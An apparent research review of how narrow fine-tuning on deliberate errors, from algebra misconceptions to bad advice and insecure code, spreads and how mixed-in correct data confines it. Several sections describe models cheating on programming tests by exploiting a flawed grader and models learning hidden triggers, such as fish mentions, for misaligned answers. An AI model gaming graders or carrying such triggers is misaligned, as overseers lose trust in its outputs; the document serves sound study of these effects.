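The training loss gives some reason to expect that a small share of correct solutions could be enough. Suppose the training data mixes correct solutions with M1 solutions, which add the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it. No M1 solution starts from an equation without a bracket, such as 4x = 3 + 9, so every training solution that does is correct. For these equations, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct next line a probability close to 1, whether correct solutions make up 5% of the mixture or 50%. A larger share only makes the model reach that probability sooner.

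The ratio matters more if the same kind of request appears with both kinds of solution. Suppose that a bracket equation continues with the wrong line in $n_m$ examples and with the correct line in $n_c$, and that nothing in the request indicates which is wanted. If the model gives the wrong line a probability of *q*, the loss at that line is proportional to

$$-\,n_m\log q-n_c\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at

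$$q=\frac{n_m}{n_m+n_c}$$

This is 80% at a ratio of 0.25 and 50% at a ratio of 1.0. Correct examples of other equations should therefore cost the misconception almost nothing, while correct examples of the *same* equations, requested in the same way, should weaken it as their number grows. (A model that always writes its most probable line would hide this until the two were nearly equal.)

### How much accuracy came back

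In the 2024 study, OCA for M1 was 23.15% with no correct examples. It rose to 87.43% at a ratio of 0.25 and 90.81% at 1.0, so the smallest amount of correct data produced 95% of the total gain. For M11, where the pupil moves terms across the equals sign without changing their signs correctly, OCA rose from 26.39% to 88.34% at a ratio of 0.25. Sonkar and colleagues found that, across most misconceptions, 100 to 200 correct examples often brought OCA above 80%.

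Liu and colleagues report CA_NA, the more useful measure. Averaged over misconceptions, Llama's CA_NA recovered with 200 to 400 correct examples, while its MA stayed between 90% and 95%. They describe a similar pattern for the other two models.

Llama had needed far more correct solutions to learn the algebra, but the mixed runs apparently started from the model already trained on them, so the correct examples only had to preserve a skill, as replay did for Marek and colleagues' small model.

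The figures for M1 are inconsistent. The 2024 paper reports an OCA of 87.43% with "just 100 correct examples" and at a ratio of 0.25, which would mean 400 erroneous examples. But the starting OCA of 23.15% is the figure the paper's appendix gives for 800 erroneous examples, and 100 correct examples would then be a ratio of 0.125. The appendix also follows M1 up to 800 correct examples, which fits a maximum ratio of 1.0 only if there were 800 erroneous ones. So either the 100 should be 200, or the ratio was half what the paper states. Correct examples made up 20% of the mixture in the first case and 11% in the second.

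Even 800 doesn't quite follow the rule for choosing $n_m$, which requires an MA above 90%, because M1's MA at that point was 89.65%. This hardly affects the conclusion.

These results don't establish a minimum. If the lowest ratio tested gives most of the benefit, a lower one might too, and for M1 it possibly did. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ratio or the number of correct examples matters, because $n_m$ stayed fixed for each misconception and the two rose together. Keeping 200 correct examples while raising the erroneous ones from 800 to 3,200 would separate them. If OCA stayed high, developers could protect a model with a fixed number of correct solutions, however many errors they wanted to train in.

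### What happened to the misconception

M1's MA was 89.65% without correct examples and above 90% with as many correct examples as erroneous ones, so the correct data did not visibly weaken the error. M11's MA rose from 92.97% to 98.44% as the ratio of correct to erroneous examples increased from 0.25 to 1.0.

A rise is plausible because a slip after the intended mistake also counts as a miss. A pupil with M11 turns 5x + 2 = 3x + 8 into 5x + 3x = 2 + 8, and still has to simplify this to 8x = 10 and find x = 1.25. Correct examples give practice in these later steps. The runs with more correct data were also longer, and the erroneous solutions were mixed in throughout, so the model was trained on each of them just as often.

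The rise may also be smaller than it looks. M11 applies to only one type of equation, T14, so with the stated 500 test problems its MA should be a multiple of 0.2%, but neither 92.97% nor 98.44% is. Both match a test of 128 problems exactly, with 119 and 126 answers that fit the misconception, though a multiple of 128 would also work. If there were 128 problems, the difference is seven answers, a little over twice its standard error. That is still decent evidence that the correct examples did not weaken M11, but weak evidence that they strengthened it.

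For M8, where the pupil multiplies only the constant in a bracket, Liu and colleagues report that MA rose from 90.2% at 400 "samples" to 94.5% at 3,200. They don't specify which examples they count as samples. If the samples are correct examples added to a fixed number of erroneous ones, their number grows eightfold, while the three listed ratios differ by a factor of only four, so the researchers may have run more ratios than they list. If the samples are erroneous examples, the rise shows that more examples of M8 teach it better, but not whether it survives correct data.

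M4 and M5, the two misconceptions that make the pupil multiply by the outside number twice, are the exceptions. In the mixed runs they had lower MA than the others, and their OCA rose more gradually. They are a poor test of whether a misconception survives, because Llama had hardly learned them to begin with. For M4, no amount tested met the rule for choosing $n_m$, and the paper doesn't give the number used instead.

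Sonkar and colleagues also suggest that misconceptions, once acquired, are stable in the model. The mixing experiment wasn't designed to test that, because the model saw correct and erroneous solutions in the same run. To test stability, researchers would first train the model on the misconception, then continue with correct solutions alone and measure how long MA stayed high. Stability matters if a developer wants to fine-tune a simulated pupil again, for example to make it more talkative.

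### Scores that add up to more than 100%

A model that gives one answer to each equation and makes the M1 mistake on 90% of the applicable problems can't have an OCA above 77.5%, but the reported OCAs are 87.43% and 90.81%. To reach 90.81%, the model must have solved at least 63% of the applicable problems correctly, yet its MA on those problem types was over 90%.

The 2024 paper usually gives the number of types as 16, but its list has no T13 and one passage gives the total as 15. With 15 types, the limit is 76%, which makes the conflict slightly worse.

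An answer can count as both correct and mistaken, because on a few equations the M1 error gives the right result. For example, 2(1 × 2) and 2 + 1 × 2 both equal 4. To explain the overlap, this would have to happen on more than half of the applicable problems. But after 3,200 erroneous examples and no correct ones, Llama solved only 0.2% of these problems, so such coincidences must be very rare.

A mislabelled score is more plausible, since the same paper appears to present M1's CA_NA as its OCA elsewhere. If that happened here too, there is no conflict, because CA_NA doesn't include the applicable types. The model's CA_NA would then be 87.43% at a ratio of 0.25, just short of the required 90%, and the model would pass at a ratio of 1.0.

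Mislabelling can't explain everything, though, because two of the error-only results have the same problem:

- M20, where the pupil turns *Ax* = *B* into *x* = *B*, applies to every type, so it has no CA_NA that could be confused with OCA. With 100 erroneous examples its MA was 94.52%, which leaves room for an OCA of about 5%. The paper describes OCA as dropping to 24.48% at 800 examples, so it was presumably even higher at 100. An equation that simplifies to 1*x* = *B* would count as both correct and mistaken, but such equations would have to make up about a fifth of the test.
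- M14 and M15, which swap addition and subtraction, together reached an MA of 98.05% with 3,200 examples. On the types where they apply, about 20% of answers were nevertheless correct. The M14 answer is correct only when the number to be added is zero.

The researchers probably measured MA and correct accuracy on separate sets of answers. If so, the sets differed in either the kind of equation or the request, because with new equations of the same kind the two shares would still add up to about 100% at most. Different kinds of equations could explain some cases. For instance, M6 concerns brackets with a negative number in front, so a test of M6 might use only those, while the test of correct accuracy used all bracket equations. But M1 affects every equation of its four types, so no choice of equations from those types would let a model both make the mistake and avoid it.

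The remaining explanation is that the requests differed. For example, one might ask for the solution of a pupil with M1 and another for the correct solution. The tutor model's prompts must have made such a distinction, and the markers in the biology experiment did too. Neither algebra study gives the wording of its requests to the student models, so this explanation is an inference from the scores.

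### What a difference in the request would mean

If the erroneous and correct solutions came with different instructions, the student model's scores have the same weakness as the tutor's. The model could have learned when to play the pupil but not which equations M1 affects, as in this example:

| Request | Equation with a bracket | Equation without a bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Solve as the pupil | M1 answer | wrong |
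| Solve correctly | correct | correct |

This model would meet both conditions for a student model if the researchers measured CA_NA with the second request, but it would fail as a simulated pupil on 4x = 3 + 9.

A well-behaved pupil would give the correct answer in the top right cell, and the scores for M1 fit that equally well. The mixed training may have taught both distinctions. CA_A would help to show whether the model holds the misconception under every request or switches with the instruction, since it should be near zero in the first case and high in the second. Sonkar and colleagues planned to analyse the trade-off between MA and CA_A, among other things, but they report CA_A only for the error-only runs. As with the tutor, the decisive measurement is CA_NA under the pupil's instruction, which would take only a second pass over the existing test problems.

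M11 gives the best evidence that a real boundary between equations is possible. It applies only to T14, so a high MA takes away little from OCA. At a ratio of 0.25 the model's MA was 92.97%. If it gave one answer per problem, its CA_A was between 0% and about 7%, and its score on the other 15 types follows from the OCA of 88.34%:

$$\mathrm{CA}_{NA}=\frac{16\times 88.34\%-\mathrm{CA}_A}{15}\approx 94\%$$

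So M11 would meet both conditions with only a fifth of the mixture correct. The same calculation gives a CA_NA of about 28% before the correct examples were added. The calculation may still be wrong for M11, even though M11's figures don't show the conflict. If the researchers used two kinds of request for M1, they probably used them for M11 as well. CA_A could then be anything up to 100%, which would put CA_NA as low as 87.6%.

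The switch between instructions also affects how to interpret the error-only results. If the tests of correct accuracy asked for correct solutions, the M1 model got about 80% of the unaffected equations wrong without being asked to imitate a pupil. The damage would then have spread across instructions as well as types of equation, much as the bad financial advice in Zhao and colleagues' experiment appeared without its session number.

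### How many examples is 0.25?

The studies give the initial algebra training as 2,000 solutions *per type*. They give the later numbers, such as 800 erroneous and 200 correct examples, without saying whether these are also per type or are totals. The answer changes the real ratio a great deal. M1 covers four types and M11 covers one. If the correct examples came from all 16 types, a nominal ratio of 0.25 with 800 erroneous examples could mean any of the following:

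| How the studies counted | M1, correct to wrong | M11, correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are totals | 200 to 800 (0.25) | 200 to 800 (0.25) |
| Both numbers are per type | 3,200 to 3,200 (1.0) | 3,200 to 800 (4.0) |
| Only the correct examples are per type | 3,200 to 800 (4.0) | 3,200 to 800 (4.0) |

If the first count is right, 12 or 13 correct solutions of each type were enough to keep Llama's algebra largely intact, which would be surprisingly few. If either of the other two is right, the correct solutions equalled or far outnumbered the wrong ones, and the recovery would be expected.

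The wording of the 2024 paper leaves unclear whether its example counts are per type or totals. It calls 800 examples of M1 "less than half the number needed for correct problem-solving", a comparison with 2,000 that makes sense only if both numbers are per type. But it also describes the 100 correct examples for M1 as a small number, which suggests a total, since 100 per type would mean 1,600 solutions. "100 correct examples" more naturally means a total, but the comparison with 2,000 is a reason not to rely on that reading.

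It is also unclear from the studies whether the correct examples came from all 16 problem types, only the types where the misconception applies, or only the types where it doesn't. M1's scores suggest that the mixture included correct solutions to bracket equations. If OCA really was 90.81%, the model solved most of the applicable problems when asked for correct answers. That would be surprising after training on 800 wrong solutions to such problems and no correct ones, although a distinct instruction alone might have protected the skill.

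If the correct examples did include bracket equations, their requests almost certainly differed from those in the wrong examples. Suppose the requests were the same, with 800 wrong solutions on four bracket types and 800 correct ones spread evenly over 16 types, including those four. Each bracket type would then have 200 wrong solutions and 50 correct ones, so the best value of *q* would be 80%. A model that gave wrong solutions with that probability could not have an MA above 90%. A model that always wrote its most probable line could, but it would solve almost no bracket equations correctly, so again it could not reach the OCA of 90.81%.

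A reader with the program and the training files could answer these questions in minutes, since both together must contain the requests, the types and the counts. The 2024 paper describes MalAlgoPy as a library but does not link to its code. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose the requests, types and counts themselves, and two careful attempts at "a ratio of 0.25" could differ sixteenfold in the amount of correct data.

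## Which correct examples set a boundary?

The algebra studies leave unclear which types of equation the correct examples came from, and this may matter more than the ratio. Suppose a developer wants a model to make the M1 mistake on brackets and to solve everything else correctly. The developer could add any of these to the erroneous solutions:

- correct solutions to equations without brackets, which is the context that needs protecting
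- correct answers to history questions, which is an unrelated context
- correct solutions to bracket equations, requested in the same words as the wrong ones, which is the same context as the error with no cue to tell the two apart

Nobody appears to have compared these mixtures on algebra. Researchers have tried all of them on other narrowly trained behaviours, with very different results.

### Fifty targeted examples or four thousand general ones

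Bakman and colleagues tested two remedies for context confusion on the models that had carried advice about research data over to personal data.

As one remedy, the researchers mixed in 500 to 4,000 general safety question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, using only answers with a "safe" label, which covers 19 categories of harm. This did not reliably reduce misalignment, which remained high even with 4,000 pairs, four times the size of the original training set. Adding more pairs sometimes made it worse.

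The other remedy was to add 50 questions about personal data, with good answers, to the 1,000 original examples. This brought misalignment back to its level before training. The ratio was one protective example to 20 original ones, while the lowest ratio in the algebra experiments was one to four.

The training loss may explain this, because it pushes hardest on tokens the model finds unlikely. If the model would have given a safe answer anyway, training on that answer changes little except the model's style. The damage here was narrow and hardly showed on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so most general safety examples had nothing to correct. The models had instead begun to get the questions about personal data wrong. Those questions resemble one another enough that a correction to one carries over to the rest, as in the linear example.

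The test was favourable because the researchers took the 50 examples from the same generated set as the test questions. They also knew which context was at risk, and a developer usually would not. Few people would guess that advice on breeding farm animals could affect a model's answers about equality between men and women. This is less of a problem for algebra, because the designers have a list of the types that each misconception should not affect.

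The same contrast appeared when Bakman and colleagues changed only the prompt given to the trained models. Showing a model 2 to 32 good answers from the affected context removed nearly all the misalignment, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts lowered the misalignment rate by at most 6 points on privacy and sometimes raised it on the other two tasks.

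### General data can repair general damage

With emergent misalignment, general data worked well. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on law, medicine or security. They mixed in harmless requests with ordinary answers from a public dataset called WildGuardMix. Then they tested each model on 24 general questions and on 30 unseen questions from its training domain. These are the results for bad legal advice:

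| General examples added | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 1% | 12.4% | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |

Five per cent, or about 270 correct examples, removed nine tenths of the misalignment on general questions but barely changed the bad legal advice. The same amount lowered general misalignment from 26.3% to 1.4% after training on bad security advice, and from 19.8% to 4.4% after bad medical advice. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones recur across all four datasets. With Qwen2.5-32B, 5% also helped, though less for medical advice, where misalignment fell from 35.4% to 11.3%.

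This is consistent with the privacy result. Emergent misalignment affects many kinds of question, so a random sample of ordinary requests includes plenty that the model has begun to answer badly, and the general data therefore came from the context that needed protecting. Legal questions are also easy to recognise by topic, so the model could learn to answer them badly and the others well. Kaczér and colleagues note that their general data reduced misalignment more than good examples from the training domain did in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

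The main drawback was that the model gave more incoherent answers. Among coherent answers alone, misalignment still fell from about 33% with no added data to about 1% with 20%. The researchers count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, so more incoherence lowers the overall misalignment rate, but it doesn't explain the drop among coherent answers.

The incoherence seems to come from using answers written by a different model. When the researchers instead mixed in the original Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to the WildGuardMix requests, incoherence at 20% added data was 16.1%, compared with 33.4% before, and misalignment was 1.3%. With the 32B model, incoherence almost disappeared. Another model's answers contain many tokens to which the model in training assigns low probability, so training on them also teaches it the other model's style. The model's own earlier answers start out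 probable and have a strong effect only once fine-tuning begins to move the model away from them. The correct examples in the algebra studies were probably closer to a model's own answers. The models had already been trained on 32,000 solutions by the same program, so the added solutions looked much like what they would have written.

### Choosing the examples that a damaged model gets wrong

If protective examples work by correcting answers that the model has begun to get wrong, it should help to select for this. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example *d* by comparing how unlikely its answer is for misaligned models and for the original aligned one:

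$$s_d=\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}_{\mathrm{mis}}(d)-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{al}}(d)}{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

Here 𝓛 is the average loss per token of the answer, the bar denotes an average over several deliberately misaligned models, and *ε* prevents very small losses from dominating. To protect a model trained on bad legal advice, the method uses misaligned models from the other three domains, so it doesn't require knowing the harmful data in advance.

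Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals of harmful requests, which misaligned models often comply with. After the researchers filtered out these refusals, 5% of selected data lowered general misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B to between 0.3% and 1.5%, compared with 0.6% to 4.4% for randomly chosen data.

In the 32B model, the selection was less useful. The filtered examples did about as well as random ones at 5%, and the unfiltered ones did much worse on three of the four datasets. After training on bad legal advice, misalignment was 13.8% with the unfiltered selection and 3.2% with random data. A large gap in loss is evidently not enough to make an example useful. The general test questions are mostly harmless, and learning to refuse dangerous requests may do little to improve answers to them. The examples have to correct something in the model and also resemble the questions on which its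 answers need protecting.

### Unrelated chat and web text

A third group, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), found almost no benefit from adding ordinary conversations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they trained models on bad financial, medical and sports advice, with and without conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Adding the conversations reduced misalignment slightly for some topics, but the topic of the bad advice made far more difference.

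This is hard to reconcile with the WildGuardMix results. Both groups added everyday requests to the same sort of bad advice, and both counted coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment. The results may differ because UltraChat contains mostly requests that a misaligned model still answers normally, such as summarising an article. Computing *s_d* for samples from the two datasets could test this. Differences in the models or training settings could also explain the conflict, which remains unresolved.

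Narrow training also changes how a model processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues ran models on random web text before and after narrow training and compared their internal states at the first five tokens. The average difference contained information about the training data, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers amplified this difference and added it to a trained model's internal states as it answered ordinary requests, the model wrote text similar to its training data. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking included recipes in unrelated answers.

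They propose that the model can lower its loss by representing the training examples' theme all the time, because every example shares it. To test this, they took the part of the model's state that lies along the difference and reset it to its value before training. The loss on the training data rose, and in two of three models the loss on web text fell.

A change that affects the model on every input makes it somewhat worse at predicting web text, so training on web text counteracts the change. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. But this only counteracts the part of the change that shows up on web text. A habit that appears only when someone asks for advice would not increase the loss there, so training on web text would not remove it. The algebra equivalent would be mixing M1 solutions with history questions. This might stop the model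 from writing about brackets in a history essay, but the model could still get 4x = 3 + 9 wrong.

Unrelated text can also weaken the intended behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the web text that removed the traces also made the model less likely to treat the false facts as true. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and in Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size as the Llama model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

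### Right and wrong answers to the same kind of question

The clearest data on mixing right and wrong answers without a cue come from Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples from one domain at a time and varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. The questions gave no indication of whether a right or a wrong answer would follow. A language model then graded each trained model's answers to about 100 new questions from the same domain. The table shows the share it graded as poor or harmful when the wrong training answers were obviously wrong:

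| Correct share of training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| 25% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant in one place and as dramatic in others. The counts of bad answers support the milder description, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 4% bad answers in code and none in the other domains. The fine-tuned models did give far fewer "excellent" answers. In finance, for example, the model trained on 10% wrong data gave 16, against 89 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. But the comparison includes no model fine-tuned on only correct data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop.

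The correct examples in this mixture compete with the error, as right and wrong solutions to identically worded bracket equations would. Each correct example makes the error less likely in the context where a developer might want to keep it.

Ouyang and colleagues found that models trained on around 50% correct data already gave about nine good answers in ten. They tested the models at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable token. If the probabilities had simply matched the shares of right and wrong answers in the data, the models would have switched from mostly wrong to mostly right answers only at around 50% correct data. GPT-4o presumably favoured the right answers strongly before this training, and one pass through the data was not enough to overcome that.

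Correct examples reduced bad legal answers far more than general examples did. When Kaczér and colleagues added one general example for every two pieces of bad legal advice, the rate of misaligned legal answers barely changed. In the GPT-4o experiment, raising the share of correct examples from 10% to 50% cut the rate of bad legal answers from 90% to 8%. The total stayed at 6,000 examples, so some of that drop may have come from having fewer wrong ones, but the 50% mixture still contained 3,000 wrong examples.

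Correct answers from the same domain also stopped the error from spreading. After training on subtly wrong financial advice, the model gave "evil" answers to 38.9% of questions outside finance when 10% of the data was correct, 5.0% when 25% was correct and none when 50% was correct. At 50%, however, it gave no poor or harmful financial answers either. This method therefore suits cleaning a dataset but not building a simulated pupil, which has to keep making the error.

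### Replaying the model's own earlier answers

A cue makes it possible to use the same questions with both kinds of answer. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed that all of a model's roles share a default persona, tried to protect that persona directly. They call their method persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid s_{tr},x)\big]+\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_{ref},x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{ref},x)\big)\Big]$$

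In this formula, *f*₀ is the model before training and *f_θ* is the model being trained. The first term trains the new behaviour under the training prompt *s_tr*. The second applies under a reference prompt *s_ref*, for which Zhao and colleagues used the model's default, with no added system prompt. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The formula therefore penalises any change in the model's output under the default prompt, but allows changes under the training prompt.

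The penalty is closely related to adding correct examples. Written out, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_0\,\|\,f_\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim f_0}\big[\log f_0(y\mid s_{ref},x)\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim f_0}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid s_{ref},x)\big]$$

The first part doesn't depend on *θ*, so training can't change it. The second part is the ordinary training loss on answers that the original model wrote under the reference prompt. So instead of computing the penalty, one can sample such answers and add them to the training data, which is the replay version of the method.

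Zhao and colleagues tried both versions on two behaviours, cheating on programming tests and mentioning goblins. The training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", under which both behaviours had spread widely:

| Model and behaviour | Method | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | none | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| | penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| | replay | 85.1% | 9.2% |
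| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | none | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| | penalty | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| | replay | 86.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | none | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| | penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| | replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | none | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| | penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| | replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The behaviour survived under the training prompt in every case. Replay raised Qwen's cheating under that prompt from 69.0% to 85.1%, for no obvious reason. Llama's fell slightly, so it is safer to conclude that replay doesn't weaken the behaviour than that it strengthens it.

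The protection extended well beyond the default prompt to prompts the penalty did not cover, including a noir detective, an angel and a Python programmer. This fits the idea that the default is close to the other roles, so what the model learns there carries over to them. The protection was weaker for Llama's cheating, which still appeared about a quarter of the time.

A cue does little to confine an error unless training also includes examples without the cue. The fixed session number alone did little to confine Llama's bad financial advice, leaving a gap of only about 8 points between prompts with and without it. When Zhao and colleagues kept the same number but added the penalty, the misalignment rate was 68.8% with the number and 3.3% without it, because the penalty trained the model to use the number.

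### The same penalty in the wrong place

A penalty on change can also prevent a model from learning the intended behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty that compares the new model with the old one on the *training examples*. One of their tests used arithmetic problems in which the symbols have new meanings, a task much like learning a mal-rule. In one version, plus means multiply and the multiplication sign means add, so a model has to work out (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 as 8 + 2 − 2, which is 8.

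Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on this version from zero to 30.0%, and fine-tuning with general examples mixed in raised it to 28.5%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at zero. On two versions that swapped other symbols, accuracy was 1% and zero with the penalty, and above 34% with general examples. These figures also come from single runs, but the difference is large.

The penalty favours the old answer to the same questions for which the training data gives a new one, so the two compete, as right and wrong answers do in the GPT-4o experiment. Weakening the penalty helped in some cases. For insecure code, one setting removed most of the general misalignment and kept nearly all of the insecure code. For bad legal advice, none of the five settings did both. A developer who wants to keep M1 should therefore apply such a penalty only to equations without brackets.

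### Why the behaviour vanished in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks to a program that solved the problem, but also to one that defined its own test function and ran it without an error. Without a penalty, the model exploited the flaw in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, even when told not to.

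For this setting they reversed the direction of the penalty, which for a given request *x* becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_\theta\,\|\,f_0)=\mathbb E_{y\sim f_\theta}\left[\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid s_{ref},x)}{f_0(y\mid s_{ref},x)}\right]$$

They added this penalty to the reinforcement-learning loss with a weight of 0.05. The answers *y* now come from the model in training, so the penalty is large when that model writes answers the original would rarely have written under the default prompt. With the penalty, the exploit appeared in at most 0.2% of answers under each of the four test prompts, including the training prompt, where the penalty does not apply.

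Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis is that the two kinds of training supply the behaviour differently. In fine-tuning, every example demonstrates it, so the loss keeps demanding it under the training prompt whatever happens elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, the model has to stumble on the exploit before training can reward it. They sampled 16 answers to each problem. If the exploit has probability *p* in each, the chance that at least one of the 16 contains it is

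$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 15% at *p* = 1% and 0.16% at *p* = 0.01%. A penalty that makes the exploit less likely under the default prompt will probably make it somewhat less likely under the training prompt too, because the same parameters produce both answers. The model then rarely finds the exploit, so training rarely reinforces it.

This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to start the penalised training from a model that already uses the exploit often. If the penalty works by preventing discovery, the exploit should survive under the training prompt. The grader gave full marks for honest solutions, so the model could get full marks without finding the flaw. The penalty might work less well where the unwanted behaviour is the only way to a high reward.

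Accuracy under the training prompt was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.2% with the penalty. An ordinary penalty of the same weight, applied under the training prompt itself, also eliminated the exploit but left accuracy at 40.7%. Each method had three runs, with standard deviations of up to 6.3 points, so the differences in accuracy are less certain than those in cheating.

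If a simulated pupil has to keep a misconception, the misconception should be taught through worked examples, because a model rewarded for wrong answers might never produce it while something else keeps its behaviour from changing.

### What makes a correct example protective

Most of these results fit a rule with two conditions. A correct example limits the spread of an error if the model would otherwise get that kind of request wrong, and if something in the request distinguishes it from the erroneous examples. General safety data failed to protect privacy because the models still answered most general questions well. Correct legal answers weakened the bad legal advice because nothing in the requests distinguished the correct examples from the bad ones. Ordinary requests limited emergent misalignment so well because they met both conditions. The UltraChat result fits the rule only if the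 misaligned models already handled those conversations normally.

The rule also explains how a ratio as low as 0.25 could be enough in algebra, as Sonkar and colleagues found. Error-only training damages nearly all the other equations, so a correct solution to almost any of them repairs some of the damage, and the equation itself shows whether it contains a bracket. The ratio alone is a poor guide to whether the misconception will be confined, because 200 correct solutions to badly chosen equations could be useless or could erase the misconception.

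One experiment would test this directly. Take 800 erroneous solutions for M2, which multiplies only the x term in a bracket and applies to types T9 and T12. Then add 200 correct examples, drawn each time from a different source:

| Source of the 200 correct examples | Expected MA | Expected CA_NA |
|---|---|---|
| types without brackets | high | high, except perhaps on T8 and T10 |
| T8 and T10, which have brackets but not the M2 step | high | high on T8 and T10, less certain elsewhere |
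| T9 and T12, requested in the same way as the errors | lower | largely unprotected |
| history questions | high | low |

T8 and T10 are probably the types most at risk from M2, because they look most like the training problems. If so, a few dozen correct examples of these types might do more to confine the error than hundreds of simple equations such as 2x = 8.

The added examples should also match the erroneous ones in form. The apparent cure in *An Emergent Mirage* came mostly from a difference in answer length, and once that difference was removed, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The same problem can arise in algebra, because bracket equations tend to be longer than the simplest types and take more steps to solve. If all the correct examples were short, a model could learn to make the M2 mistake on long equations instead of on the right brackets. Including equations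 such as 5x + 2 = 3x + 8, which is about as long as 3x = 2(4x + 5) but has no bracket, would make that shortcut fail during training.

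## Does the boundary fall where it was meant to?

Correct examples teach a model to tell two sets of training data apart, but the training loss doesn't determine which difference the model uses. For instance, if the bracket equations are also longer than the rest, the model may use length instead of the bracket.

A small linear example shows how two such features might share the effect. Suppose that the bracket and the length of an equation have strengths $s_b$ and $s_l$ in the model's internal representation, and that training gives them weights $w_b$ and $w_l$. If every erroneous example has both features and every correct example has neither, the data require only that

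$$s_b w_b+s_l w_l=1$$

where 1 stands for the full tendency to make the mistake. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The smallest pair gives a long equation with no bracket the following share of the tendency:

$$s_l w_l=\frac{s_l^2}{s_b^2+s_l^2}$$

If length is twice as strong a feature as the bracket, this share is 80%, while a short equation with a bracket gets only 20%. Adding correctly solved long equations without brackets forces $s_l w_l$ to zero, so the whole effect then comes from the bracket.

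Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, use a regression model of this kind to explain a surprising result. In several experiments, a model tied a behaviour to an incidental feature of the prompt only after the researchers added similar training examples with neither the feature nor the behaviour. The effect was strongest when the added examples closely matched the others in task and format. Closely matched contrasting examples can therefore also sharpen an unintended boundary.

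### Poisonous recipes and fishing trips

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which a single feature separated the good examples from the bad. It had recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or a dangerous step, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for fish or seafood.

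They then asked eight general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party. They selected these three questions for the paper's main results, and the size of the effect varied a good deal among all eight.

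A person reading the training data would probably describe the rule as "poison the fish dishes". The model had learned something broader, because it also answered badly when asked about earning money at sea, which involves neither a recipe nor a fish. An evaluation with ordinary questions would have missed this. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs.

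The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixture, but the appendix shows some for GPT-4.1 even with 10% fish recipes, and more as that share increased.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

Real training sets usually mix examples that differ in many ways at once. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary requests that GPT-4.1 had answered helpfully. They tested the trained models on the eight general questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The rates are averages over three training runs:

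| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

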